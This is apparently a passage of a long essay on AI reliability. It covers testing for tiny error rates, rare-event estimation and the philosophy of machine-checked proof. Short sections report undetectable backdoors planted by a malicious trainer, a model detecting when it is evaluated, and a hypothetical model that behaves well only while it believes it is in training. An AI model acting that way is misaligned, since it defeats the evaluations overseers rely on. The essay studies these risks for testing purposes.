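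Many problems that must be solved step by step are probably outside that class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give as examples deciding whether two points in a network are connected and working out what follows from a set of if-then rules, which is much like the task Zhang and colleagues gave BERT. These limits depend on unproved but widely believed assumptions about which problems are harder than others. If those assumptions are right, extra layers let a transformer handle longer chains of rules in one pass, but some chains will always be too long for it.

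Written-out steps remove this limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on the number of steps:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.
- If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

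*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves the closely related result that a transformer can imitate a circuit by writing roughly one step for each component.

When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. V3 erred partly because it received the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters.

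The one-pass limit doesn't explain every failure that occurs when a model doesn't write out its steps. DeepSeek-V3.2's trouble with linking three equalities, for example, seems more likely to come from a learned shortcut, since a network with dozens of layers should be able to do three steps in one pass. The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and BERT's failure shows that training may not find them. Errors can also accumulate as a model writes more steps.

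### How low the error rate could go

The results differ in which systems they limit and in what they still allow.

| Source of the limit | What it applies to | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable problems | Every program, including provers | Never being wrong, if the program may leave questions open |
| A truth chosen to contradict the model | Every program, including provers | An extremely low error rate, and perfect accuracy about a fixed truth such as logic |
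| Too few random examples | Every learner that has no other information | A very low average error, or exactness with chosen examples or stated rules |
| Calibration on arbitrary facts | Models that imitate text faithfully | Abstaining on those facts, and very few errors where there is a rule to learn |
| A fixed number of layers | Transformers that answer without written steps | Solving the same problems with enough written steps |

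None of these results sets a minimum error rate for logical reasoning, so even a model that makes no logical errors would be consistent with all of them. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT made no logical errors on one small class of problems, and researchers have found a correct algorithm inside a few small trained networks.

The theory gives less reason to expect that ordinary training will reach zero errors. Once a model's average error is low, training does little to change its behaviour on rare cases, and György and colleagues expect it to fail on those cases. If a model did reach zero errors, its developers might not be able to tell. Checking every pair of 20-digit binary numbers in the comparison task would take more than a trillion questions, and questions in ordinary language have far more possible forms.

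## What testing can show about a model that almost never errs

Developers can test a language model on only a small sample of the questions people might ask it. A perfect score on that sample limits how high the error rate could be, but the limit falls slowly as the sample grows. Developers would need about three million tests without a mistake to support the claim that a model errs less than once in a million questions.

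### The rule of three

Suppose a model answers n questions, picked independently and at random from those it will face in use, and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that perfect score was (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

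p ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors on n independent questions, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's o3 got all 289 of McGinness and Baumgartner's short deductions right, so its error rate on such questions is probably below about 1%. A reliable thousand-step argument needs an error rate per step about a thousand times lower than that.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Marking time at ten minutes per answer |
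|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 work-years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250 work-years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250,000 work-years |

The last column is there because every test needs a known correct answer. A program can generate millions of questions and answers for a simple task, such as comparing two numbers, but somebody has to work out whether each argument in new mathematics is right.

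A model that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its error rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of answering three million questions without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it must err no more than about once in 28 million questions. Testers can decide in advance to allow one mistake, but they then need about 4.7 million questions to support the same claim.

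Even very low failure rates matter because people use the models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

### The lesson from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

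In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

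Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

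Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the aviation standard in about 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because developers can run many copies at once without waiting for real users. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. For a language model, checking the answers is likely to be a bigger obstacle than generating them.

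Both papers conclude that testing can't establish reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini write that even if engineers built such a system, they would not know it until people had used it for a very long time. British nuclear regulators responded with guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, requiring a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests.

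### What prior knowledge can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation also includes what people believed before the tests and shows how much the results should change those beliefs.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with almost no prior opinion about a program. After it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer's probability that it will survive a further time t is

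t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The same formula applies to answering questions. After three million correct answers, a model has a 50% chance of getting every one of the next three million right, and about a 0.3% chance of getting every one of the next billion right.

An observer who starts out more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already puts that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

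Tests are much more informative about large error rates than small ones. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be perfect or to err once in 1,000 questions. After 10,000 correct answers, they can be almost certain that it is perfect, because the flawed version would have had about a 0.005% chance of answering every question correctly. If the flawed version instead errs once in a billion questions, it would pass three million tests 99.7% of the time, so a perfect score raises the probability of perfection only from 50% to about 50.1%.

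Test scores alone cannot justify confidence that a model's error rate is zero rather than tiny. People can read the rules of a theorem prover's kernel and sometimes prove that the code follows them. A proof about a language model's weights could justify the same confidence, if anyone could produce one. Without such a proof, developers might point to earlier models they built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Ten successes out of ten would give 92%, but only if the new product is like the old ones.

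### When the sample misleads

The rule of three applies only to questions like those in the test. For example, three million random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers would have a 94% chance of exposing the learner that confused "at least as large as" with "larger than", because they would probably include a few equal pairs. With 40-digit numbers, the chance falls to about one in 370,000, so the learner would almost certainly pass despite being wrong about every equal pair.

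Testers who use only one wording of a request can miss a failure that is much more likely with another wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely several models were to answer a harmful request instead of refusing it. They then had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Logical errors may be less sensitive to wording than these failures to refuse.

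Mistakes in the answer key cause a different difficulty. If one reference answer in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 3,000 mistakes in three million tests, and someone will have to examine them all. It is worse when the model and the key share a mistake, because the wrong answer then counts as right. If markers overlook a share m of the model's errors, at random, a perfect score limits the error rate only to

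3 / (n × (1 − m)).

A test becomes ten times weaker if its markers miss 90% of errors. Many developers use language models as markers, and these models may miss a fallacy for the same reason the tested model made it.

The calculation also assumes that each question is an independent trial. Suppose a program makes three million questions by putting different names and numbers into 3,000 templates. If the model tends to get every version of a template right or every version wrong, there are effectively only 3,000 trials, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of only 0.1% on the share of templates it gets wrong.

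Combining two models, like voting, helps less when their errors are not independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Measuring how often two very reliable models fail together would take millions of tests, and combining them was meant to avoid that much testing.

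A low average error rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave when somebody looks for inputs that make it fail. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. When it always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A person who keeps trying until something works will find failures that an ordinary user would almost never see. Automated optimisation can also find such failures, for example when training rewards whatever a marker accepts.

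### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Plain sampling is wasteful because nearly every test of a good model is a success. Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in normal use and q(x) its probability under the altered sampling. Each failure counts as

p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1, and the average over all the samples estimates the true failure rate. If the alteration makes a particular failure 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

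Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

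Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. It records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than plain sampling.

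Such a method could still be useful where failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same three models. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the recombining method tended to estimate it too high. Their own method treats a rare event as a series of more common ones, as a one-in-a-million event could be six one-in-ten events in a row. It was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu conclude that people should choose a method based on the consequences of a mistake. Someone checking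 for catastrophic failures may prefer estimates that are too high.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary samples without a failure would show only that the rate was below about 0.6%. Even with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, supporting a claim of one failure in a million would require marking 150,000 to 300,000 answers instead of three million.

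This method's weakness is that it needs the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered sampling rarely produces some of the original's failures, the estimate can become erratic or collapse, even though the altered model fails more often overall. For example, someone who altered a model to make more arithmetic mistakes might learn little about how often the original misuses a theorem.

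Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause it partway through many answers, generate more continuations of those that seem likely to go wrong, and give each continuation less weight so that the average stays correct. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling to estimate that rate. But a version that selected stories by how toxic they already were needed more samples than plain sampling, so the gain depends on predicting early which stories will become toxic.

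Extrapolation goes beyond the failures that testers can sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each question in a test was to produce a specified bad answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. If p is that probability, they converted it to the score

−ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They found that the highest scores grew roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores therefore let them forecast the worst question in a much larger set.

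When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the sample, always with questions from the same source. The method also needs moderately risky questions to extrapolate from. There might be none for the learner that was wrong only about equal numbers, since it could be almost certain to answer every unequal pair correctly and every equal pair wrongly.

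### Faults that tests may never trigger

Someone can design a fault to escape even a very large test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a fault that no feasible amount of testing will detect. The result is about deliberate sabotage, so it gives no reason to think ordinary training produces such faults.

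A model could also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated. Testers can no longer assume that a model treats test questions like any others, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily reason better or worse in it.

Wu and Hilton consider the worst case, a model that looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to everything the model could encounter in use, then estimating the probability that the model does something catastrophic on an input drawn from it. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. The probability could be far too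 small to estimate by plain sampling, and importance sampling would help only if testers could find inputs that trigger the behaviour.

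## Whether a perfect record would justify belief

Testing can show at most that a model rarely errs on questions like those in the test. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that no record of success, however long, would give mathematical justification for believing a theorem on a model's word. They hold this even if future models met any standard of reliability people set, such as getting 100% of test cases right.

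Someone who hears from a leading expert that a theorem is true has a good reason to believe it, but not the kind of mathematical reason that a proof provides. Tanswell and Berg accept that a reliable model could leave people almost completely certain of a theorem, but they object to the kind of certainty it would give.

### Plus and quus

Their argument adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein in 1982. People have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, so there is some enormous number N that no total has exceeded. Kripke invented an operation called "quus" that agrees with "plus" on every sum anyone has done. In Tanswell and Berg's version, it differs only when the total is larger than N. For example:

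a quus b = a + b if a + b is at most N, and 5 otherwise.

Applied to a language model, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers train the model on a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, which agree on those examples and disagree elsewhere.
3. The model may therefore have settled on a deviant pattern, such as quus instead of plus.
4. Past success doesn't exclude this, because a model with the deviant pattern would have given the same answers so far.
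5. The model's record therefore makes its next answer only probable, and that is not mathematical justification.

The deviation could also involve small numbers. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model that gives 4 for 2 + 2 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. Testers could ask for 2 + 2 thousands of times without finding the error.

Kripke's puzzle is usually about what makes it true that a person means plus rather than quus. Tanswell and Berg don't need to settle that question. They assume that models don't follow rules at all. A random number generator might happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence fits the rule "add 2", but that is no reason to expect 16 next.

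The third step describes something that does happen. The BERT network that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic problems had learned to use clues such as the number of rules in a problem, and it looked competent until the proportions of the problems changed. But the many patterns that fit the examples aren't equally likely to be learned, because training favours some over others. A model is unlikely to learn a special exception for line 1,389 from text that contains no such exception. To make the doubt serious, Tanswell and Berg need evidence that models pick up deviant patterns more readily than people do.

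### Why people are supposed to be different

Children also learn to add from a finite number of examples, so the argument seems to count equally against human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not general sceptics. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extrapolate differently from the same examples and can easily correct any differences. Mathematical knowledge depends on this widespread agreement. Language models don't share that background, and users already know that these models err in strange and arbitrary ways.

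This last claim is about particular machines at a particular time. Tanswell and Berg reject the simpler argument that models are too unreliable to trust, because it would be "hostage to future developments", but their own argument has a similar weakness. If models stopped making strange mistakes, the case for treating them differently from people would have to rest on how they learn and on their lack of a shared human background. Even that lack is a matter of degree, since a model's training text is a large record of human culture.

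The evidence about strange errors is mixed. Tanswell and Berg mention early models that could prove √2 irrational but often failed with √3, though they acknowledge that newer models do much better. The mistake behind OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts was a sign error, as Xena notes, and people often make those. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that when models were shown a false inference from their own proofs in isolation, they often rejected it. A model whose concept of valid inference differed from ours would probably have accepted it both times, so these mistakes look more like carelessness. But models still fail some questions that almost anyone would get right, though most recent examples involve pictures.

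A theorem prover can also contain a quus-like rule. Lean's kernel had a good record for years, which did not reveal the bug behind the false Collatz proof. But once people knew about the bug, the developers could read the code, see where it departed from the intended rule and correct it. People can rarely do that with a language model, whose rule, if it has one, is spread across billions of numbers.

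### A false step that lasted forty years

If shared human practice protects mathematics, it should catch serious errors in important proofs. The classification of finite simple groups is a good test. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups. The classification lists every finite simple group, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

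Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification theorem was complete, but one part was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. Aschbacher then wrote that "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem" (quoted in the Klein Project's *the enormous theorem*).

The mathematicians involved expected a proof of this length to contain errors. They relied on what Joshua Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call fixability. A proof is fixable if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics.

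In October 2026 the company Axiom Math tested that belief. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). But in 34 places Axiom had to depart more notably from the published argument.

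*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes two of these errors. One was in a lemma by Aschbacher and Smith, which states that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 when the equation requires it to be 2. Changing the equation to an inequality made the lemma true, but later reasoning had used the equality, so Axiom had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

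The other was more serious. In 1986 John Walter published a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a whole group from part of its structure. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always produces simple groups in the same family. The agents found that the operation can lead from the group PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7), which isn't in the family. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) stresses that the theorem and the classification are both true, although Walter's proof was flawed.

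At first this error didn't look fixable in Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's sense. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the agents used an idea of Solomon's from 1976 to prove a new result about groups, which appears with the repaired proof in a 35-page paper. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter repair using older methods, without the new result. Experts could therefore have repaired the proof with existing mathematics, but it would be an exaggeration to call the repair easy when nobody had noticed the problem for forty years.

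Group theorists can agree that Walter's step fails as soon as they see the counterexample, so his mistake was not a case of quus. Tanswell and Berg argue that people can't count on this kind of agreement with a model. But Walter's mistake still creates a dilemma about justification, because from 2004 to 2026 mathematicians accepted the classification on the basis of a proof with a false step. If they had mathematical justification anyway, then a proof can provide it despite a serious hidden error. If they didn't, the standard is so strict that one of the best-known theorems in mathematics failed to meet it for decades.

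Tanswell and Berg see part of this problem. They write that a proof with errors is, strictly speaking, no proof, but that the mere possibility of error can't rule out mathematical justification, since that would lead to general scepticism. Their objection to models must therefore be about where the confidence comes from, not the small chance of error that remains. Philosophers have argued about the source of such confidence since computers first helped to prove a famous theorem.

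### A proof that nobody has read

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which a computer took more than a month to check. Nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a traditional proof because it wasn't surveyable, meaning that a rational person couldn't understand it and verify it as a whole. Readers also had to accept that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That premise comes from experience, so Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem empirically, much as they know the result of an experiment. Traditional proofs are supposed to give a priori knowledge,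 which rests on reasoning alone.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that somebody did the calculations correctly. Proofs written without computers can also be too long for anyone to survey, as the whole classification of finite simple groups is. Tanswell and Berg doubt that the four-colour proof has too many cases for a patient person to check. They count 1,482 configurations and compare them with the 17,495 levels of the mobile game Candy Crush Saga.

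Tyler Burge gave a different answer in 1998, which Duede and Davey (2024) set out and defend in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may rely on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning. She doesn't have to test her memory first, and her paper won't mention her memory. Burge calls memory a rational resource, meaning something people may rely on when they reason unless they have grounds for doubt. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because trusting it goes beyond mere reasoning.

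Burge thought that Appel and Haken's program was also a rational resource. It checked each graph as they would have, only much faster, and they could in principle say what it was doing at any moment. They could therefore know the theorem a priori. They would have lost their justification if they had learned that the computer had malfunctioned, but they didn't first have to establish that computers are reliable.

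Burge contrasts the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, that record gives people a good inductive reason to believe the next claim. Duede and Davey don't think this amounts to mathematical knowledge. Their example is a neural network that has learned to recognise which graphs can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake. If it approved all 1,834 graphs, mathematicians would have strong grounds to believe the theorem, but nobody could say how it had judged any of them.

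People can also check a program they doubt in ways that work less well for a network. They can run it on a different machine, write a second program from the same description or formalise the proof, as Georges Gonthier did for the four-colour theorem. Running a network on another machine would reproduce any deviant pattern it had learned.

### A test with a known chance of error

The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers separates reliability from proof more cleanly than the four-colour theorem does. To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. Choose a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, called the base, and find the remainders when n divides

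a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(2^(s−1) × d).

If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite, meaning it has smaller factors.

If n = 25, then n − 1 = 2^3 × 3. With base 2 the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is composite. With base 7 the first two are 18 and 24. 25 passes, although it isn't prime, because 24 is n − 1.

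An odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of the bases. (For 25, the misleading bases are 1, 7, 18 and 24.) After k rounds with independently chosen bases, the chance that a composite number has passed every time is therefore at most

4^(−k).

Ten rounds bring the chance that a composite number passes the test below one in a million. A number that passes can have a higher chance of being composite, because composite numbers are much more common than primes. Only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. If someone picks such a number at random and it passes ten rounds, the chance that it is composite could be about 0.1%. Twenty rounds reduce that to about one in a billion.

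Mathematicians don't count a successful Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, even though a long proof by a person may easily have a higher chance of error. Yet they accept the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Tanswell and Berg conclude that reliability doesn't explain the difference, and they compare a very reliable language model to the Miller–Rabin test.

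Three million correct answers in a row would support an error rate below about one in a million, which is about the same as the bound for ten rounds of Miller–Rabin. The model's bound is weaker because it applies only to questions like those in the test, and a pattern like quus could make the model wrong about every question of some other kind. The Miller–Rabin bound is a theorem about every odd composite number. The test chooses its bases at random, so nobody can defeat it by choosing a difficult number.

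Kenny Easwaran (2009) attributed the reluctance to accept probabilistic proofs to their lack of a property he called transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof". Suppose an author reports that 25 passes the test with base 7. A reader can repeat the calculation and find no mistake. But the result is evidence of primality only if the author chose the base at random, which the reader can't learn from the calculation. With a deductive proof, the reader doesn't need to know how the author found it to be convinced.

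A written proof from a model can be transferable, unlike the model's bare verdict that a theorem is true, because an expert can go through the steps and ignore where they came from. Tanswell and Berg accept this, although they think people are badly suited to checking such proofs. The rule-following argument therefore applies to people who believe the result because the model produced it, not to those who have worked through a correct proof themselves.

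Don Fallis disagrees with Easwaran about probabilistic proofs. He had argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic grounds (grounds that concern truth and knowledge) for rejecting all of them. In a 2011 reply, he accepted that mathematicians' shared goals matter but denied that transferability explains rejecting every probabilistic proof. The four-colour theorem gives him some support, because mathematicians accept it without going through the steps, even though its cases could in principle form one enormous transferable proof.

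### Knowledge from a reliable process

Reliabilists would say that Tanswell and Berg ask for too much. Reliabilism, developed by Alvin Goldman in the 1970s, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person can know what she had for breakfast without being able to explain how memory works. Similarly, someone who believes a theorem on the basis of an extremely reliable model's output could know that the theorem is true, even if nobody understands the model.

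Deciding which process has to be reliable is difficult. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem, because people can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly. A model that has learned quus is very reliable at the additions people usually ask for and completely unreliable at additions with totals above N. Reliabilists need a way to decide which description to use when a user asks about an unusually large number.

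Reliabilists can still say that if the model has learned addition, its users know the sums it tells them. If it has learned quus instead, they don't know the sums above N, and they may not realise it. The model's record can't settle which it has learned. Reliabilism therefore allows users to gain knowledge from a model, but it doesn't let them confirm that they have it in a new kind of case.

This is closer to Tanswell and Berg's position than it first appears. They allow that a reliable model may one day provide evidence that a theorem is true, provided the evidence isn't called mathematical. That may be enough for an engineer who needs a correct formula. Some mathematicians have similar priorities. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

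### An opaque model with a transparent checker

Duede and Davey agree that a model's record gives only inductive grounds for belief, but they think a proof-checker can make up for this. Suppose a model produces a theorem and a complete formal proof, far too long for anyone to read. A second program goes through the proof as a person would, checking that it starts from genuine axioms and that every step follows a standard rule. At any moment, people could in principle say what the program is doing, such as checking whether inference 15,435 correctly uses the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B".

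Duede and Davey hold that if the checker finds no error in the model's proof, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. This knowledge comes from the checker, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model or being able to survey the proof. If the model claims to have a proof but can't produce it, people have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

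On this account, people can know the classification of finite simple groups a priori from Axiom's 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Tanswell and Berg are not satisfied with such an arrangement, mainly because a model may mistranslate an ordinary proof into the prover's language. Duede and Davey avoid this problem by assuming that the model writes in a formal language from the start.

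The kernel bugs of 2026 raise another problem for their account. On Burge's view, people are entitled to rely on a program only while they have no reason to distrust it, and several soundness bugs in one summer give them one. If users then trust the repaired kernel because it has worked well since, they are relying on a premise very like Tymoczko's about reliable programs. A mathematical proof that the kernel's algorithm is consistent, such as Breitner's for con-leche, gives them a better reason to trust it. They still have to trust the hardware, but Burge would say they may do so until they have a reason not to.

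### Lean as an authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is more reluctant to call the result knowledge. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Friedman doesn't claim to know that such a result is true before studying it and becoming personally convinced.

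The standard comes from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman points out that this is impractical in most of life, but that mathematicians can often manage it because their subject is abstract. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but when people resist a claim themselves, they also improve their own ideas. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't.

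Nobody has personally studied every step of the classification, so by Friedman's standard nobody knows it, with or without Lean. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, trusting authors and referees. If accepting a proof because Lean checked it is an appeal to authority, so is much of ordinary mathematical practice.

Authorities can still differ in what supports their verdicts. A user who doubts Lean's verdict can examine the questionable part of the proof, whereas a model's bare verdict comes with no steps to examine. Even users who never look at a proof have better grounds for believing Lean, because other people can check the proof for them.

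### Knowing that and knowing why

Even with a perfect checker, people may know that a theorem is true without understanding why. A computer search showed that a Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Tanswell and Berg think it would be hard to find anyone who still expects an error in that proof, but the proof doesn't explain why the number is 17. They add that many traditional proofs don't explain their results either, so a lack of understanding can't be what distinguishes a model's output from mathematical justification.

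Even if a model's proofs were always correct, relying on them might mean losing some understanding. In a discussion from the Lean community (2025), a participant quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as writing that machine-generated proofs can be completely correct yet lack the "penumbra of additional insight and understanding" that human work produces. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment of Tao's in which an AI designs a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would gladly take it. The patient only needs to know that the treatment works, but a researcher who wants to improve it would also want to know why.

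Understanding also helps people find mistakes. Friedman once described a research problem to a well-known mathematician, who quickly identified assumptions that the result would need. Friedman and an adviser had taken months to reach the same conclusion. Someone with such intuition may notice that a claimed theorem can't be right before finding the faulty step. This check doesn't depend on the model or the prover. *Epistemic Value of Proof* does not regard formal correctness as the goal of an informal proof. In its view, a formal error matters because it reveals a difference from mathematical reasoning that works.

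Verifying a proof can also improve understanding of the mathematics. Mathematicians had correctly believed the Unbalanced Group Theorem for forty years, but Walter's argument for it could not be verified in Lean, so Axiom had to find out which step failed and why. Group theorists now have a counterexample to that step, a new theorem and two ways to complete the proof.

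## Proving that the model itself is correct

Testers can check only a sample of a model's answers. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so anyone who has its parameters, or weights, can in principle prove properties that hold for every input.

Such a proof needs a precise theorem. If f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is the property that the output should have, the theorem is:

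for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

For a network that compares two 20-digit binary numbers, X is the set of all pairs of such numbers. The property ψ is that the network answers "yes" exactly when the left number is at least as large as the right. Nobody could prove this theorem about a network that had learned "larger than" instead, because every pair of equal numbers would be a counterexample.

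### Carrying bounds through the layers

A neural-network verifier is a program that looks for such a proof or a counterexample. Most verifiers start with a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output.

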